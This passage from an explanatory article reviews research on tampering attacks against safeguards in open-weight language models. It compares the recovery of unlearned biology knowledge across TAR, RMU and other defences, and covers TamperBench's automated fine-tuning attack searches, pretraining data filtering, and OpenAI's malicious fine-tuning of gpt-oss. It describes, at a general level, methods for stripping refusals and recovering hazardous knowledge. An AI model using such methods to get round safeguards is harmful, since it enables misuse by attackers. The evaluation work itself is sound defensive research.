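| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
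| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 | 0.85 |

Tampering brought seven of the eight methods back to 57% or more with very little training. Che and colleagues say in their main text that no fine-tuning attack exceeded 16 steps or 128 examples, although their appendix lists runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. One attack, a single update on 64 passages of harmless biology text, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the methods. A single update can't teach a model much virology, so those six must have left a good deal of the knowledge in the weights. This is clearer evidence of hidden knowledge than the retain-set attack on TAR, which ran for 1,000 steps.

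TAR was not among the six. Its score after the strongest attack was 21 points lower than the next-best method's. (Che and colleagues say that one of their nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than 10 points, but the largest rise in their summary table is 8.) Che and colleagues nevertheless call its robustness "unremarkable" because the model could barely write, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2, close to the lowest possible.

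Few people would want such a model, but the damage doesn't explain its resistance to tampering. The gradient-difference model wrote almost as badly, yet its biology score went back up to 67%. TAR's simulated attacks seem to have added resistance that damage alone did not provide.

The result is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because attacks of 50 steps or fewer are far shorter than the 500-step attacks that the developers now claim TAR resists.

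TAR's very low unlearning score is less certain than its resistance. Its biology score fell by 0.42 and its general ability by 0.38. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 0.45 gives an unlearning score of 0.09. Most of the loss in general ability comes from MT-Bench, on which Qi and colleagues measured 5.3 for TAR-Bio-v2 with the better of two prompts. Substituting their figure would raise the unlearning score to about 0.54, though this is only a rough estimate because the two groups' tests differ. TAR would still rank second from last. Che and colleagues don't say whether the checkpoint in their table is the developers' or one of their own, which they trained for only 200 cycles and against shorter attacks of 16 steps.

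Besides ranking defences, Che and colleagues asked whether tampering gives a more cautious estimate of what a model can do than prompting does. Prompting gives only a lower limit, because an untried prompt might draw out more. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one LoRA and one full-parameter, recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful test even for a company that never publishes its weights.

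They repeated the exercise with nine existing models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight of these, including the TAR refusal model, had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and tampering succeeded against all of them.

### How TamperBench searches for an attack

The attacks in that comparison came from a fixed list, as did those in the TAR paper. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with a search. The team released a first version in February 2026 and an extended one for the KDD conference in August. They cite as a reason for the project a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, who also worked on the comparison above. According to the review, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers report several hundred for the best defences.

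TamperBench covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, including TAR. Each model faces nine tampering threats:

- fine-tuning on harmful answers, with full-parameter training or LoRA
- the same kind of training in French
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model on harmful answers together with a particular framing or trigger
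- fine-tuning on harmless book text, again with full-parameter training or LoRA, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguard by accident
- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model

For every pair of model and fine-tuning attack, the program Optuna runs 40 trials. In each trial it picks a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, a length between 16 and 1,024 steps, a constant or decaying schedule, a prompt format and, for LoRA, a rank. It fine-tunes the model with those settings, scores the result, and uses the scores so far to choose the next settings. For LoRA, the options other than the learning rate allow 144 combinations, more than 40 trials can cover, but the search can concentrate on settings that score well. The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much compute per run, so Hossain and colleagues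 gave it one fixed configuration.

In a sweep, the attack configuration can differ for each model, and the evaluator reports the most successful one found. Surviving the other 39 trials does not improve a defence's score. This method is much closer than TAR's averages to the maximum in the 2022 definition of the attacker's advantage.

### Keeping broken models out of the results

A search for the most harmful model may select one that has lost much of its capability. Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. When they chose the trial with the highest harm score and used no other criterion, full-parameter training lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question,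 from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but still give a criminal little help.

They therefore count only the trials that keep most of the model's general ability. From the set $C$ of attack configurations tried, they report

$$\max_{c \in C} H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \geq 0.9\, U_0,$$

where $H$ is the harm score after the attack, $U$ is the MMLU-Pro score after it and $U_0$ the score before it. Optuna itself looks only for harm, and the researchers apply the limit afterwards. Some of the 40 trials may go to configurations that the limit then rules out, so a search that took account of both scores might find stronger attacks.

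The limit is relative to the model's score before the attack, which makes it loose for TAR. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at about 45% on MMLU-Pro, so an attack must leave it with at least 40.5%. The TAR checkpoint starts at about 18%, so 16.2% is enough, and random guessing would score about 10%. An attack on TAR can therefore count as a success even if the resulting model answers few questions correctly. The test also uses only 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at a score of 18%. That is nearly as much as the 1.8-point drop the limit allows, so which attacks on TAR qualify may depend on chance.

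### What happened to the defended models

Every one of the 21 models had at least one attack that took its harm score above 0.74 within the limit. Undefended models of seven to eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Of the five published defences, TAR reduced the worst case most clearly:

| Measure | Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defence | Released TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case harm score after tampering | 0.88 | 0.76 |
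| Refusal score after malicious attacks, average | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Harm score from a second grader after malicious attacks, average | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.18 |

CRL, a defence that trains the model to group together its hidden states for harmful prompts, had a worst case of 0.87. It helped somewhat when the fine-tuning text was harmless, lowering the average harm score from 0.35 to 0.26. The remaining three defences did not increase refusals after malicious fine-tuning.

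A lower harm score can mean that the model refuses more or that it answers badly. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model scored lower than the eight-billion-parameter one (0.76 compared with 0.84) because its answers were worse, although the two refused about equally often. TAR's refusal score is much higher than the undefended model's, so bad answers probably don't fully explain its lower harm score, unless the grader mistook some incoherent answers for refusals.

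Formatting errors explain only part of the loss of general ability. The TAR checkpoint failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, and the software marked those wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by their content, the score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the 40% or more scored by the other four defended models.

They don't say which TAR checkpoint they downloaded. The refusal model would be the natural choice for a test of refusals, but they may have used a biosecurity checkpoint, because the MMLU figures they cite for comparison start at 67.3%, the unprotected model's score in the developers' biosecurity tests. If so, they tested the model for a kind of resistance it wasn't trained to have.

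To check whether the published checkpoints were representative, they also trained seven defences themselves on three models, using the original papers' settings. Their version of TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Average harm scores for Booster, CRL and two other defences were within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The Llama models trained with the last two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, were badly damaged but not hard to attack, like the gradient-difference model. They scored 7–9% on MMLU-Pro, and malicious fine-tuning still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

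Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some developers had weaker attackers in mind, so they also tried a LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and used a second search to tune the defences against it. Tuning lowered Booster's harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and that of a simplified TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. The simplified version simulates one training step instead of 64, so its result is weak evidence about the original. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harm score of 0.82 or more. A company that controls fine-tuning on its own servers might benefit somewhat from these defences, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't limit an attacker to 64 steps.

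The sweep covers only attacks within its published range of settings, which doesn't include warmup. Warmup was part of the schedule that undid TAR's biosecurity safeguard, although the lowest learning rates in the range might have a similar effect. The sweep also uses only AdamW, but when Hossain and colleagues let the search choose other optimizers in a separate experiment on an undefended Llama model, the best attacks still used AdamW. They measured refusals, not WMDP-Bio, so their results don't show how well TAR suppresses biology knowledge. Limited runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave harm scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

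Attackers can sometimes tamper with a model without training it. Abliteration, for example, removes refusals by editing the weights directly. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues named it as one of the methods that need few resources and have made tampering more accessible.

### Filtering the training data instead

Both comparisons suggest that TAR's vulnerability was common to safeguards added after pretraining, while its loss of general ability was unusually large. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, argues more generally that training added after pretraining rarely changes a model's internal knowledge deeply enough to stop someone from recovering it, and that developers should keep the knowledge out in the first place.

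They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program checked each document against a list of keywords drawn from the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of biology papers. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. The weaker filter differed only in the last stage of training, when a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training and did not noticeably lower general test scores.

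The main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP-Bio forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers ran it four times per model, twice with full-parameter training and twice with LoRA, and each run took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. EleutherAI reports a more than tenfold improvement over existing safeguards. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate to train, and because earlier tests had found that it could be broken and that it made the model's writing worse.

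Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well on biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this and complemented filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage in the prompt. Filtering may also work only for factual knowledge. The researchers tested a smaller model that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. A model doesn't need rare facts to produce an insult or agree to a request, so a filter has less to remove.

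The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot for someone who can run 100. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They did not study how much data an attacker would need.

### Why the step counts are hard to compare

It would be easy to conclude that filtering is twenty times as strong as TAR, because one withstood 10,000 steps and the other 500. The numbers don't support this. A step on 16 long passages is a different amount of training from a step on 64 shorter ones. Computation is a somewhat better measure. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the attack on the filtered models took

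$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 3.05 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or about 14 times as many as one of the 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR.

The attackers also had different amounts of accuracy to recover. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on far more text than EleutherAI's unfiltered model and scores about 70% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 52.8%. Before any attack, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% on a stricter set of multiple-choice questions and the weakly filtered one scored 33.9%. That gap of 9.7 points is much smaller than the 45 points that an attack on a TAR model can restore.

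They used the stricter questions because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. This flaw also affects the tests of TAR. A fine-tuned TAR model that reaches 45% may have learned some test-taking habits and little biology, so partial recoveries are weaker evidence than they look. Such habits can't explain the runs that passed 60%.

Fine-tuning a TAR model can uncover knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn most of it from the fine-tuning text. The filtered model's resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning therefore partly reflects how slowly a model learns a difficult subject.

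No one has attacked the filtered models as persistently as Qi and colleagues attacked TAR. EleutherAI's main fine-tuning attacks all used the same learning rate, and the researchers reported the mean and spread of the four runs rather than the best run. In a side experiment on models that had also been trained on deliberately false biology, they found that warmup made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful. They say that other attacks would probably recover more. Their appendix compares the longest attacks in a dozen papers, including 500 steps for the TAR paper and 1,000 for the re-evaluation, but these figures show how long the tests ran, not when the safeguards failed.

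### Fine-tuning one's own model for harm

A developer can also assume that any safeguard will fail and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the procedure malicious fine-tuning and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The team's threat model assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The team then played this attacker. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it on expert data and web browsing for biology, and on hacking competitions for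 cybersecurity. They did not publish the resulting weights.

The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about equal to o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and o3 equalled or beat the fine-tuned model on every test there. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

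Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss adds, because they did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm. But they may also have understated it, because their specialised datasets were small and their tools simple, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They also warn that small additions from a series of releases could add up to a large one.

One of their results complicates the case for filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology. This suggests that a modest reduction in the data accomplishes little. It doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which removed all the flagged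 text, because gpt-oss could still learn from the half that remained.

Malicious fine-tuning avoids the problem that undid TAR's original claims, because OpenAI uses it to measure the model's abilities and never claims that the model will resist attackers. Since the method doesn't make a dangerous model safe to release, it can only justify releasing one that isn't very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level, and they listed TAR among the approaches that developers would then need to build on.
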